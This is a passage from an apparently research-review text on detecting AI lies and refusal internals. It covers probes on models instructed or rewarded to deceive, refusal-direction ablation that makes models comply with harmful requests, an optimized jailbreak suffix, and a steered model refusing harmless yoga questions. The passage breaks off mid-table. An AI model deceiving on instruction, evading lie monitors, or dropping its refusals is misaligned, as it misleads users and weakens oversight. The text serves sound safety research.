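Later researchers used chat models and stated the instruction outright. Long and colleagues asked models to judge one statement at a time as "True" or "False", using three kinds of prompt. They described the model only as an AI assistant in the neutral prompt. They described it as honest and asked for a correct assessment in the truthful prompt, and described it as dishonest and asked for an incorrect one in the deceptive prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the facts.

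| Model | Simple statements, neutral | Simple statements, deceptive | Negated statements, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 10.3 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 15.9 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1 | 49.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 | 59.8 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0 | 92.2 | 61.5 |

On simple statements, only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B readily followed the deceptive instruction and systematically reversed their answers, although Long and colleagues write that all the models did. Mistral-7B kept telling the truth almost every time. A score near 50% is hard to interpret, because a model could get it by lying half the time, by guessing, or by giving the same answer to everything.

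The internal measurements cover only the two models that lied. For each instruction and each layer, Long and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the last token before the answer. The label was the answer that the instruction called for, so under the deceptive instruction a true statement had the label "False". Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, rose until around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, and then roughly leveled off under all three instructions. Under the deceptive instruction, the better of two types of probe scored 79.3% on Llama at layer 14 and 80.4% at layer 15, and 84.2% on Gemma at layer 21 and 87.1% at layer 24.

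### Whether the probes show a preserved fact

Long and colleagues argue that the model preserves a factual signal and switches the answer only in later layers. Their argument depends on the claim that a single boundary in the middle of the network predicts the instructed answer whatever the instruction. But they fitted a separate probe for each instruction, so they did not show that one boundary works for all of them.

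If such a boundary existed, it would be evidence against their conclusion. Suppose one probe at layer 14 predicted the instructed answer under both the truthful and the deceptive instruction. The activations for "Paris is in France" would then fall on the "True" side under the truthful instruction and on the "False" side under the deceptive one. They would already have switched sides by layer 14, so the later layers could not have caused the switch.

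Probes trained separately for each instruction can't settle whether the model encodes the truth or only the answer it will give. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its labels swapped. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyzes this ambiguity in detail. A probe at layer 14 would be equally accurate whether the layer encodes that Paris is in France or that the answer will be "False". The probes do show that someone who knows which instruction the model received can recover the truth from its activations, but if the model lies reliably, that person could also recover the truth by reversing its answers.

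Long and colleagues also compared activations using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that the features will be easier to interpret. The average features under the truthful and neutral instructions were nearly the same at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They shifted sharply under the deceptive instruction, most of all between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. A few features switched almost fully on or off depending on the instruction, including one at layer 16 that was active almost only under truthful prompts.

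These shifts are good evidence that the model encodes the instruction to lie, but they don't quite support the researchers' interpretation that its internal truth axis changed. The researchers averaged the features over the whole dataset, true and false statements together, which mostly removes the difference between true and false and leaves what the prompts have in common, including words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly". The shifts therefore provide little evidence about what happened to the model's judgment of the statement.

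Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether Gemma-2-9B uses the direction that such a probe finds. They fitted a truth direction to layer 20 activations under the deceptive instruction, and it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing this direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, while removing 16 random features changed fewer than 1%. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, but only partly determines them.

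Tiwari and colleagues also removed 16 features that both aligned with the probe and strongly influenced the answer. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal made the model answer "False" more often without making it more truthful. Even before the removal, the model lied poorly, answering "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, whereas a consistent liar would do so about half the time on a balanced set. This makes the high AUROC more interesting, because the activations ranked statements by truth even though the model gave nearly all of them the same answer. But the AUROC doesn't settle what the direction encodes, because a graded tendency to answer "False" to true statements could produce the same ranking, even if a general bias toward "True" usually outweighed it.

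### Truth directions that turn apart

These experiments did not compare how the same facts are arranged under the two instructions. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Representations in Motion*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They computed one truth direction from activations under an honest instruction and another under an instruction to lie, labeling statements by their actual truth both times. If lying doesn't change the model's judgment of a statement and nothing else interferes, the two directions should be parallel.

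The two directions are roughly parallel in the early layers. From about layer 9 they diverge, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite in the later layers. Yang and colleagues tried 156 wordings of the instruction to lie and found this pattern with many of them. The pattern was noisier in Olmo-3-7B, which followed the instruction less reliably. The researchers conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to comply with the instruction.

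There is another way to get the same picture. Suppose that the activations contain a truth component of strength $a$ along a direction $T$, and an answer component of strength $b$ along a direction $A$ at right angles to it. Under the honest instruction, truth and answer agree, so the measured direction is $aT + bA$. Under the instruction to lie they disagree, so it is $aT - bA$. If $T$ and $A$ have length 1, the cosine between the two measured directions is

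$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

Early on, before the model has settled on an answer, $b$ is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. When the two components are equally strong, the cosine is 0. When the answer component is three times as strong as the truth component, the cosine is −0.8. The measured directions rotate even though neither component changes direction, and the truth component remains at the end, at a third of the answer component's strength.

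The original judgment could survive the rotation. Averaged over prompts, the cosine in Yang and colleagues' lying experiments dropped by about 1.45 between early and late layers. If it started near 1, it ended near −0.45, which in this simple model would make the truth component about 0.6 times as strong as the answer component. This doesn't prove that the judgment survives, because the cosine would also stay above −1 if there were no truth component and the answer component's directions under the two instructions weren't exactly opposite.

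The size of the drop also needs a baseline. The same statements appear under both instructions, so even an arbitrary split should give nearly parallel directions in the early layers, where the instruction has had little effect, and less similar ones later. Yang and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the truth labels 10,000 times. The drop for lying was far larger than the drops from shuffled labels. For sycophancy, where the prompt told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion, the drop was 1.16, and shuffled labels often produced one at least as large (p = 0.63). Yang and colleagues still present sycophancy as a second case of the same rotation, although the evidence for it on this test is much weaker.

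The rotation also appeared without dishonesty, when Yang and colleagues described an object on Alice's left and asked which side it was on for Bob, who sits opposite her. The average drop was 1.40, almost as large as for lying. This fits the idea that late layers carry the answer, whatever the reason it differs from the original fact. On questions that the model reliably got wrong, true and false statements separated less clearly, and no single direction described the difference well. The contrast suggests that a lie, unlike an ordinary error, starts from a fact that the model has available.

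### Instruction, belief and executed lie

Models don't always lie when told to, and these failures are useful in the same way as the mistakes in the refusal experiments. Yang and colleagues compared honest answers, successful lies, and failed lies, in which the model answered truthfully despite being told to lie. They tracked the activations through the layers along two further directions.

One direction is the difference between the mean activations for honest answers and for successful lies. Researchers computed it without using failed lies, yet failed lies fell with the successful ones along it. This direction therefore seems to track the instruction to lie, whether or not the model carries it out.

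The other direction is the difference between successful and failed lies. Those two groups are bound to differ along it, so the informative result is that the honest answers fell with the failed lies. This direction seems to track whether the model is going to give a false answer. Along the direction for truth, failed lies matched neither the honest answers nor the successful lies.

An instructed lie involves the instruction to lie, the model's judgment of what is true, and its answer. Zhao and colleagues had to separate only two things, the model's judgment of a request and its response. Studies that compare honest prompts with lying prompts can easily mistake the instruction for the judgment or the answer. If a model is told to lie about where Paris is but answers that it is in France, the instruction is present and the judgment is presumably intact, but the model hasn't lied. A detector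 for the instruction would raise a false alarm here, and it could miss a lie that no prompt had requested. A detector for the lie itself would get this case right, but finding that signal doesn't show that the model's judgment persists while it lies.

A classifier using all three directions identified the kind of trial 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On instructions with unfamiliar wording, it was right 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried prompts that never mention lying but reward it, such as playing a salesperson who earns more by overstating a product's quality. A classifier trained on explicit instructions was right 68% of the time on these prompts, and one trained on these prompts was right 76% of the time on explicit instructions. The two settings have something in common, although classifiers lose much of their accuracy when moved from one to the other.

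The experiment defines a failed lie by the facts, not by what the model believes. If a model wrongly believed that a true statement was false and lied about it as instructed, it would answer "True", and this would be counted as a failed lie. Using well-known facts makes such cases less common, but some of the failed lies may be of this kind, which could be one reason why they match neither group along the truth direction.

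### Comparison with the harmfulness design

The honesty experiments have better data for decoding. They use hundreds or thousands of clearly labeled statements, whereas the harmfulness experiments relied on perhaps a dozen wrongly refused requests for some models. But Zhao and colleagues applied the same reference points to every request, whatever the model's response, so they could conclude that a request's position varied with its harmfulness. Long and colleagues refitted their probes for each instruction, so they could not make the equivalent comparison. Yang and colleagues made part of that comparison by comparing directions across instructions, but the directions match only in the earlier layers.

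Models' harmfulness judgments and refusals are clearest at different positions in the text, but there is no equally clear result for lying. Marks and Tegmark found that models encode a statement's truth at the end of the statement, but they had not instructed the models to lie. Long and colleagues read only the last token before the answer, where the refusal experiments suggest the response would be encoded.

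In both sets of lying experiments, the instruction comes before the statement, so the activations at the end of the statement may already reflect it. If the instruction came after the statement, it could not affect those activations, because attention can't draw on later positions. The model's judgment of the statement at that point would therefore be unchanged, and the experiment would have to show that the model still used it.

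Research on honesty has mostly separated belief from report by layer rather than by position. The proposal is that a judgment forms in the middle layers and the answer changes in later ones, but on Llama-3.1-8B the two stages overlap. The truth directions start to diverge at about layer 9, where Long and colleagues' probes were still below 60%. The probes plateaued only around layers 14 to 16, after the instruction had already shifted the sparse-autoencoder features. The studies used different data, so the layers may not line up exactly, but the judgment does not seem to be complete before the instruction begins to affect it. The harmfulness experiments have a similar difficulty in the layers where steering works best.

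The causal evidence is stronger for separating harmfulness from refusal than for separating belief from report. In the reply inversion test, the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects on the same question. Yang and colleagues changed both the answers and the rotation by copying attention activations from lying runs into honest ones, but they say this suggests only that the two changes share a cause. Tiwari and colleagues showed that a truth direction affects the answer during instructed lying, but the effect could have come from removing a planned answer rather than a judgment.

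Steering a model while it lies would be a closer equivalent to reply inversion. If the steering makes a false statement look true, an honest model's answer should move from "False" to "True", while the answer of a model that lies based on its own judgment should move from "True" to "False". Steering along a direction that encodes only the answer the model is about to give should move both models' answers the same way.

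## How to tell a judgment signal from an expected-answer signal

Steering could distinguish a direction that encodes a statement's truth from one that encodes the model's upcoming answer. But researchers usually confuse the two earlier, when they fit a probe on examples where "true" and "expected answer" always have the same label.

Dylan Jayabahu studied this kind of aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. A system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. In the main experiments, the prompt also gives a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with a single letter. The code changes on every trial, so a probe can't find the bit just by reading which letter the model is about to give.

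Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, the value a good player would report. The two are equal on ally trials and opposite on rival trials. The prescribed answer comes from the rules of the game, so it stays the same even if the model makes a mistake.

### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On ally trials, the true answer is also the prescribed answer. A truth probe fitted only on these trials therefore has the same training activations and labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, so the two are the same probe under different names.

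The name starts to matter on rival trials. Let $s_i$ be the probe's score on trial $i$ and $t_i$ the true bit. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,t_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,t_j=0} c(s_i, s_j)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of trials with each bit, and $c(s_i, s_j)$ is 1 if $s_i$ is larger, 0 if $s_j$ is larger, and ½ for a tie. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative groups swap places, because a rival should hear the opposite of the truth. Each pair of trials then contributes $c(s_j, s_i)$, which is $1 - c(s_i, s_j)$. Averaging over all the pairs gives

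$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - A_{\text{truth}}$$

For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.6 and 0.2, and two with bit 0 score 0.9 and 0.5. The trial with bit 1 outscores the trial with bit 0 in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the truth AUROC is 0.25. The other three pairs give a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.75.

Jayabahu confirmed the identity in 751 combinations of model and layer, with no deviation beyond rounding error. This only checks the code, since the identity follows from the labels. The identity means that a truth probe scoring 0.01 on a deceptive model is also a prescribed-answer probe scoring 0.99, so such a low score need not mean that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

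### A four-trial example

A probe's output can reverse even if the activations still encode the truth. Suppose that activations at some late layer have two components, one of size 1 that follows the true bit and one of size 2 that follows the prescribed answer. The table shows one trial of each kind.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Activation | Ally-fitted score | Mixed-fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
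| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

In the ally trials alone, the difference between the two group means points along (1, 2). The dot product of each activation with this direction gives its ally-fitted score. These scores are right for both allies and wrong for both rivals, so the truth AUROC on rival trials is 0.

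The activations are the same as before, but the fit now includes all four trials. Each value of the true bit occurs once with each prescribed answer, so the prescribed answer averages out within each group. The direction becomes (1, 0), and the probe gets all four trials right.

If the answer component had size 0.5 instead of 2, the ally-fitted direction would be (1, 0.5), and a rival trial with bit 1 would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is on the correct side. In this simple picture, the ally-fitted probe classifies rival trials correctly until the answer component becomes larger than the truth component. We would therefore expect the probe to work in early layers and reverse in later ones.

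### What happened in trained models

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward answers that earn more points. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and lost 1 or 2 points for doing the opposite. After training, it lied to rivals on every evaluation trial and almost always told allies the truth.

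The table gives the AUROC of truth probes on rival trials, at the final layer and just before the answer. It also includes models that Jayabahu only instructed to deceive rivals.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
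| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The results across layers roughly fit the simple picture. In the rewarded Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe read the bit correctly in the middle layers and began to fail around layers 24 to 26 of 42. By the end of the network, its readings were almost completely reversed. The mixed-fitted probe read the bit perfectly from layer 4 onward.

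The mixed-fitted probe is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign flipped. A flip would give the two directions a cosine of −1, but at the final layer of the rewarded Gemma model it was 0.53. A flipped probe would also get the ally trials wrong, so anyone using it as a monitor would have to know when to flip it, and so already know when the model has reason to lie.

Jayabahu separated the rival trials by true bit and found that each model in the last two rows gives rivals the same value every time. That value is false about half the time by chance, so the average lying rate can make these models look like selective liars. Their probes, fitted on ally trials, did not reverse on rival trials. Agreement with the labels on ally trials therefore doesn't establish what a probe tracks, and what it tracks on other trials depends on the model.

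### Refitting can create a difference

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or model they compare, as Long and colleagues did for each instruction. If the scores then differ, the difference may come from the activations or from the probe.

Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it frozen, and refitted a separate probe for each of the other 14 wordings. The frozen probe's AUROC on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so it never reversed. The refitted probes' AUROCs on the same trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on their own would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of the truth.

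The gap was largest for the most forceful wording, which demanded a lie on every request from a rival. With that wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual check on unseen data from the same setting could not have revealed the disagreement.

Refitting a probe is sometimes better than freezing it. In another test, a mixed-fitted probe frozen on one version of the game fell to 0.282 on a harder version, where refitted probes reached 1.000. Freezing tests whether the rule the probe already learned still works, while refitting tests whether any linear rule does. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to check what changed before concluding that the model lost anything.

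### When the labels agree most of the time

Lie-detection studies often label an example by whether the prompt asked for a lie. This label is aliased with actual lying to the extent that the model obeys. If each question appears once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one, and every answer is either true or false, the two labels agree at the rate

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

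where each $d$ is the share of false answers under that instruction. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Gemma-2-9B never lied under the honest instruction and lied 89% of the time under a mild deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 94.5% of trials. Applied to Long and colleagues' neutral and deceptive prompts with simple statements, the formula gives about 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.52 for Mistral-7B, which mostly ignored the instruction to lie. The same instruction label is thus a good proxy for lying in one model and almost useless in the other.

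When the labels usually agree, it also takes more trials to find out which one a probe tracks, because only the disagreements are informative. At 95% agreement, an experiment needs about 500 trials to expect 25 disagreements. If the model always obeys, there are no disagreements, so adding trials doesn't help.

Jayabahu tried this test on Gemma with probes fitted to detect the deceptive instruction. Among trials with that instruction, probes that also detect lying should rank lies above truthful answers. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one held-out wording of the instruction and 0.080 for another. These results are poor support for treating an instruction detector as a lie detector, though they don't show one direction reversing, because the probes for the two wordings came from different fits.

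### What the game leaves open

The main limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. A perfect mixed-fitted probe may only be detecting a copy of the input that the model has carried forward. The probe already works at layer 4, which fits this explanation. The result shows that the bit is still available just before the answer, which is much weaker than showing that the model has a belief about it.

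Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to work out the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts use "more" instead of "fewer", so the bit can't be determined from the numbers or the rule alone. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. This late appearance is good evidence that the probe was not copying a word from the prompt.

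But none of the models tested on this version deceived reliably. Gemma lied on 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer only 73.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B lied on 63.9% of rival trials. Three attempts to train a selective liar with rewards all failed. So the evidence includes a reliable deceiver whose bit the probe might have copied, and unreliable deceivers with an inferred bit, but no reliable deceiver with an inferred bit.

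The mixed fit also used more data, with 700 examples against roughly 350 for the ally fit. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The extra data seem unlikely to explain the whole result, because a score of 0.006 reflects a consistent reversal rather than a noisy fit, and more ally trials would not remove the ambiguity.

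Mixed fitting can also be impractical because it requires labeled examples of the model in the situation where it deceives. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has caught lying may have none.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the mixed-fitted probe detects. Jayabahu steered the instructed Gemma model along each direction at layer 32 and measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. Steering along the ally-fitted direction moved this rate between 16% and 93%. Steering along the mixed-fitted direction, which is the better probe for truth, moved it only between 37% and 52%. The ally-fitted direction may have more influence because it contains more of the answer itself, but a push toward saying "1" on every trial could produce much the same result.

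Removing a direction also failed to show whether the model needs the bit. The model's behavior stayed the same, but a newly fitted probe could still recover the bit perfectly from the altered activations, so the removal had not erased the information.

### The same problem for harmfulness

Jayabahu's argument also applies directly to Zhao and colleagues' design, although Jayabahu did not study refusal and Zhao and colleagues do not describe their design in these terms. "Harmful" corresponds to the true bit, and "refused" corresponds to the prescribed answer. The two labels always agree on the refused harmful and accepted harmless requests used to compute the reference means, so the fit can't be used to tell whether the resulting score measures harmfulness or refusal.

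The accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones serve the same purpose as the rival trials. Each is either harmful or refused, but never both, so a score's AUROCs for harmfulness and for refusal again sum to one. On these requests, the score tracked harmfulness at the last instruction token and the response at the last template token, so aliasing in the fit doesn't by itself undermine Zhao and colleagues' conclusion.

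So the conclusion depends on the mismatched requests, which differ from the reference requests in more than how the model responds to them. In the table, JailbreakBench is another collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca is a set of ordinary instructions.

| Group | Role | Where the requests came from |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | Reference | AdvBench, JailbreakBench |
| Accepted harmless | Reference | Alpaca, XSTest |
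| Accepted harmful | Test | Largely Sorry-Bench, also AdvBench and JailbreakBench |
| Refused harmless | Test | XSTest only |

The refused harmless requests come from XSTest, which also supplied part of the harmless reference group and none of the harmful one. A score that tracked XSTest's style would place these requests on the harmless side without representing harm. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues print, the refused harmless requests are also questions, while the plain harmful requests are commands.

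Style alone should also have put these requests on the harmless side at the last template token, but they fell on the refused side there. However, wording does not affect the two positions equally, because the last template token is the same for every request, while the last instruction token is whatever word or punctuation mark the request ends with. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that this final instruction token explained nearly all the variation in harm-direction scores in 71 of 75 pretraining runs of 1-billion-parameter models. Of the instructions used to compute the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

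The confound may be much weaker in the results of Zhao and colleagues, who used larger models and a different mix of requests, but they do not report a check for it. The reply inversion test is the best reason to think that the confound doesn't fully explain their results. If the direction encoded only how a request ends, it is not obvious why it would make Qwen2 answer that a harmless request could cause harm. This argument is weaker for Llama, because the later attempt to repeat the test failed in comparison with random directions.

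Zhao and colleagues partly separated harmfulness from refusal in the reference data for Latent Guard. They added harmful requests that the model had accepted, from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, to the harmful reference group, along with refused ones from Sorry-Bench, and report that this improved classification. They kept all the refused harmless requests for testing, so the harmless reference group still contained only accepted requests.

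### Older doubts about lie detectors

Levinstein and Herrmann raised a broader version of these concerns in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). According to Jayabahu, they argued that existing probes fail to generalize and that there are conceptual reasons to doubt that such probes measure what a model believes.

Later work has answered part of the empirical objection. As Jayabahu recounts, Bürger and colleagues explained why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. These probes mix a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Including negated statements in the training data separates the two, which is the same remedy as adding rival trials. Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a similar ambiguity in models they had fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in some contexts. In those contexts, probes trained on truthful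 contexts usually still predicted the correct answer in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead.

The conceptual objection is harder to answer, because all these probes use the facts as labels. On questions that a model gets right, the labels can't separate what is true from what the model believes. Lu (2026) looked at cases where the two conflict and, according to Jayabahu, showed that a probe's success in new settings isn't enough to establish that it detects correctness. A probe for belief should follow the model's mistakes, so it needs testing on questions that the model consistently gets wrong, rather than on easy facts about capital cities.

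### Controls for a judgment probe

A claim that a probe reads a judgment would be much more convincing with the following controls:

1. Include all four cells in the fit, meaning every combination of judgment and response. If one cell is too small to fit on, it should at least be in the test set. Researchers should also report the model's behavior separately for each cell, since an average can make a constant answer look like occasional lying.

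2. Score one frozen probe in every condition and report it next to the refitted ones. Zhao and colleagues' fixed reference means do this across the mismatched requests. Yang and colleagues computed a new truth direction for each instruction, so it would help to know how well the honest direction ranks statements while the model lies.

3. Match the surface form. Harmful and harmless requests should come from the same sources, have similar phrasing and end in the same token. In honesty experiments the same statement can appear under both instructions, but the instructions still differ in their wording. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu's detectors for the deceptive instruction were near chance on a wording without contrasting cues such as "truth" and "falsehood", although they transferred well between wordings that had them. By layer 20 they transferred to every wording. Changing the answer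 letters at random removes one further shortcut.

4. Run a causal test in which the judgment and the expected answer predict different outputs. Reply inversion is an example for harmfulness, and steering a model while it lies would be the equivalent for honesty. If the test removes a direction instead, the researchers need to fit a new probe afterwards to check that the information has really gone.

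## What remains when refusal is removed

A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might encode the model's judgment that a request is harmful, its upcoming refusal, or both. One way to test this is to remove the direction and see how the model behaves. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

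### The refusal direction

For each model, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, at different layers and at the formatting tokens that follow a request. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that most affected refusals with little change to the responses to harmless requests. Ablation projects this refusal direction out of the model's activations.

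In Llama 3 8B, ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%, and the share of responses that a safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse ordinary requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

More responses were safe (15%) than were refusals (1%) because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. When asked for a bomb tutorial, the ablated Gemma 7B suggested baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb.

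Refusal also came back in some models when they had a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On a second set of harmful requests, the ablated Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses 79.9% of the time without a system prompt and 22.6% of the time with its default one, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The same prompt made little difference to the ablated Qwen models. Llama 2 may still have been able to tell which requests the prompt ruled out. Or the prompt may have made it more reluctant to answer any request, which can't be detected by testing only harmful ones.

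The "single direction" in the title is best read as one direction that is enough, though there are others. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can mediate refusal.

### What the ablated models kept

Arditi and colleagues tested the ablated models on exam questions, science questions, school mathematics and other tasks. Scores fell by less than 1% on average. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose mathematics score dropped from 48.1% to 41.8%.

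However, scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated version offered reasons for the supposed cover-up. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. An ablated Llama 3 70B still corrected a user who wanted proof that the Earth is flat, so the effect isn't uniform.

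None of these benchmarks tests whether the model still recognizes harmful requests. A model could lose that ability while keeping all its mathematical ability, and it would then comply because it no longer recognized the request as harmful. The researchers' method doesn't rule this out, because they found the direction by comparing harmful requests that models refuse with harmless ones that they accept, which doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger". The yoga answer fits that reading, although a model that has begun with "I am unable to" has to give some reason.

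The low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is evidence that removing refusal does not also remove the model's judgment of harm. If the cosine between the two directions is $c$, removing one leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the other's length. Zhao and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.1 on Llama 2, so 99.5% of the harmfulness direction's length would remain. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for the 8-billion-parameter model from the formatting token right after the request, in the part of the network where Chua and colleagues later found the two directions most entangled in Llama 3.1. Ablating that direction may have removed some of the judgment of harm too.

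One of their smaller experiments separates the two more cleanly because it doesn't alter the model. They added a nonsense string, optimized to make Qwen 1.8B accept harmful requests, to the end of 128 such requests. At the last template token, the refusal signal fell to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the refusal signal normally attend to the request, but with the optimized string they attended to the string instead.

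The string comes after the request, so it didn't change whatever the model had encoded about harm at the request's tokens, but much less of that information reached the position where the refusal forms. This is a strong argument for a separate output stage, though the experiment covers only one string and one small model.

### Moral judgment and refusal in OLMo-3

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly whether a model's judgment survives the removal of refusal. Most of the work uses OLMo-3-7B, because its developer released snapshots from different points in training.

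Reblitz-Richardson compared activations on morally loaded text (a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist) with activations on neutral text (a driver waits at a light). Three datasets gave three directions, which together span a "moral subspace". This subspace formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine with the version at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model, where the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests had a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. Random directions with similar statistics rarely exceeded 0.070.

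The figures 0.999 and 0.155 are not directly comparable. The first compares pretraining snapshots with the end of pretraining, so it had to approach 1. The precursor of refusal also approached 1 when Reblitz-Richardson compared it with its final form. A fairer comparison is how much each direction changed between the pretrained model and the chat model. The moral subspace's cosine with its earlier form fell to 0.757, a turn of about 41 degrees, while the refusal direction's cosine with its precursor was 0.155, a turn of about 81 degrees. Chat training therefore built most of the refusal direction, but it also changed the moral subspace considerably.

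Arditi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In four other models, activations before chat training already lay further along the refusal direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Both results can be true, because even a weak precursor of the refusal direction can be usable. Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by 10 units in the pretrained model. If the cosine between that difference and the later refusal direction is 0.155, the averages differ by 1.55 units along the refusal direction. This is enough to separate the two groups almost perfectly if individual requests vary by only 0.3 units along it. The models may also differ.

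After ablation, OLMo-3's refusal rate on a set of harmful and borderline requests fell from 25% to zero. Its accuracy on moral questions fell from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one scenario among the 48 forced-choice scenarios Reblitz-Richardson used.

The starting refusal rate was only 25%, which left little refusal to remove, but on the paper's second set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 57.5% to zero and moral accuracy rose slightly, to 0.79. A more serious limitation is that these scenarios don't test how the model represents the requests themselves. A model can know that stealing is wrong and still fail to represent a particular request as one for help with stealing.

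The outcome also depended on the method of removal. The ablation above changed the model's weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the refusal direction from the activations at one layer while the model ran, refusals rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, the model newly refused 33 and newly accepted 17. Removing random directions changed none of its decisions, so the refusal direction does affect them, but removing it at one layer does not simply turn refusal off.

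### Copying activity between paired requests

Ablation shows that refusal can disappear while moral judgment stays, but not what information the refusal depended on. Reblitz-Richardson studied that dependence with an interchange test on pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's funds honestly.

The test copies internal activity from one request's run into the other's, then measures how far the activations just before the answer move along the refusal direction. It then repeats this but copies only the part of the activity that lies along $k$ moral directions. The result is a share:

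$$R(k) = \frac{\text{movement when copying only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{movement when copying everything}}$$

In the first 23 pairs, for instance, copying everything moved the refusal reading by 0.083, and copying only the three-direction moral subspace moved it by 0.028, a share of 0.34. Reblitz-Richardson also calculated this share for a judgment direction, which separates approving from disapproving moral answers. The table gives the results for larger sets of moral directions, with 42 pairs for refusal.

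| Moral directions copied | Share for moral judgment | Share for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
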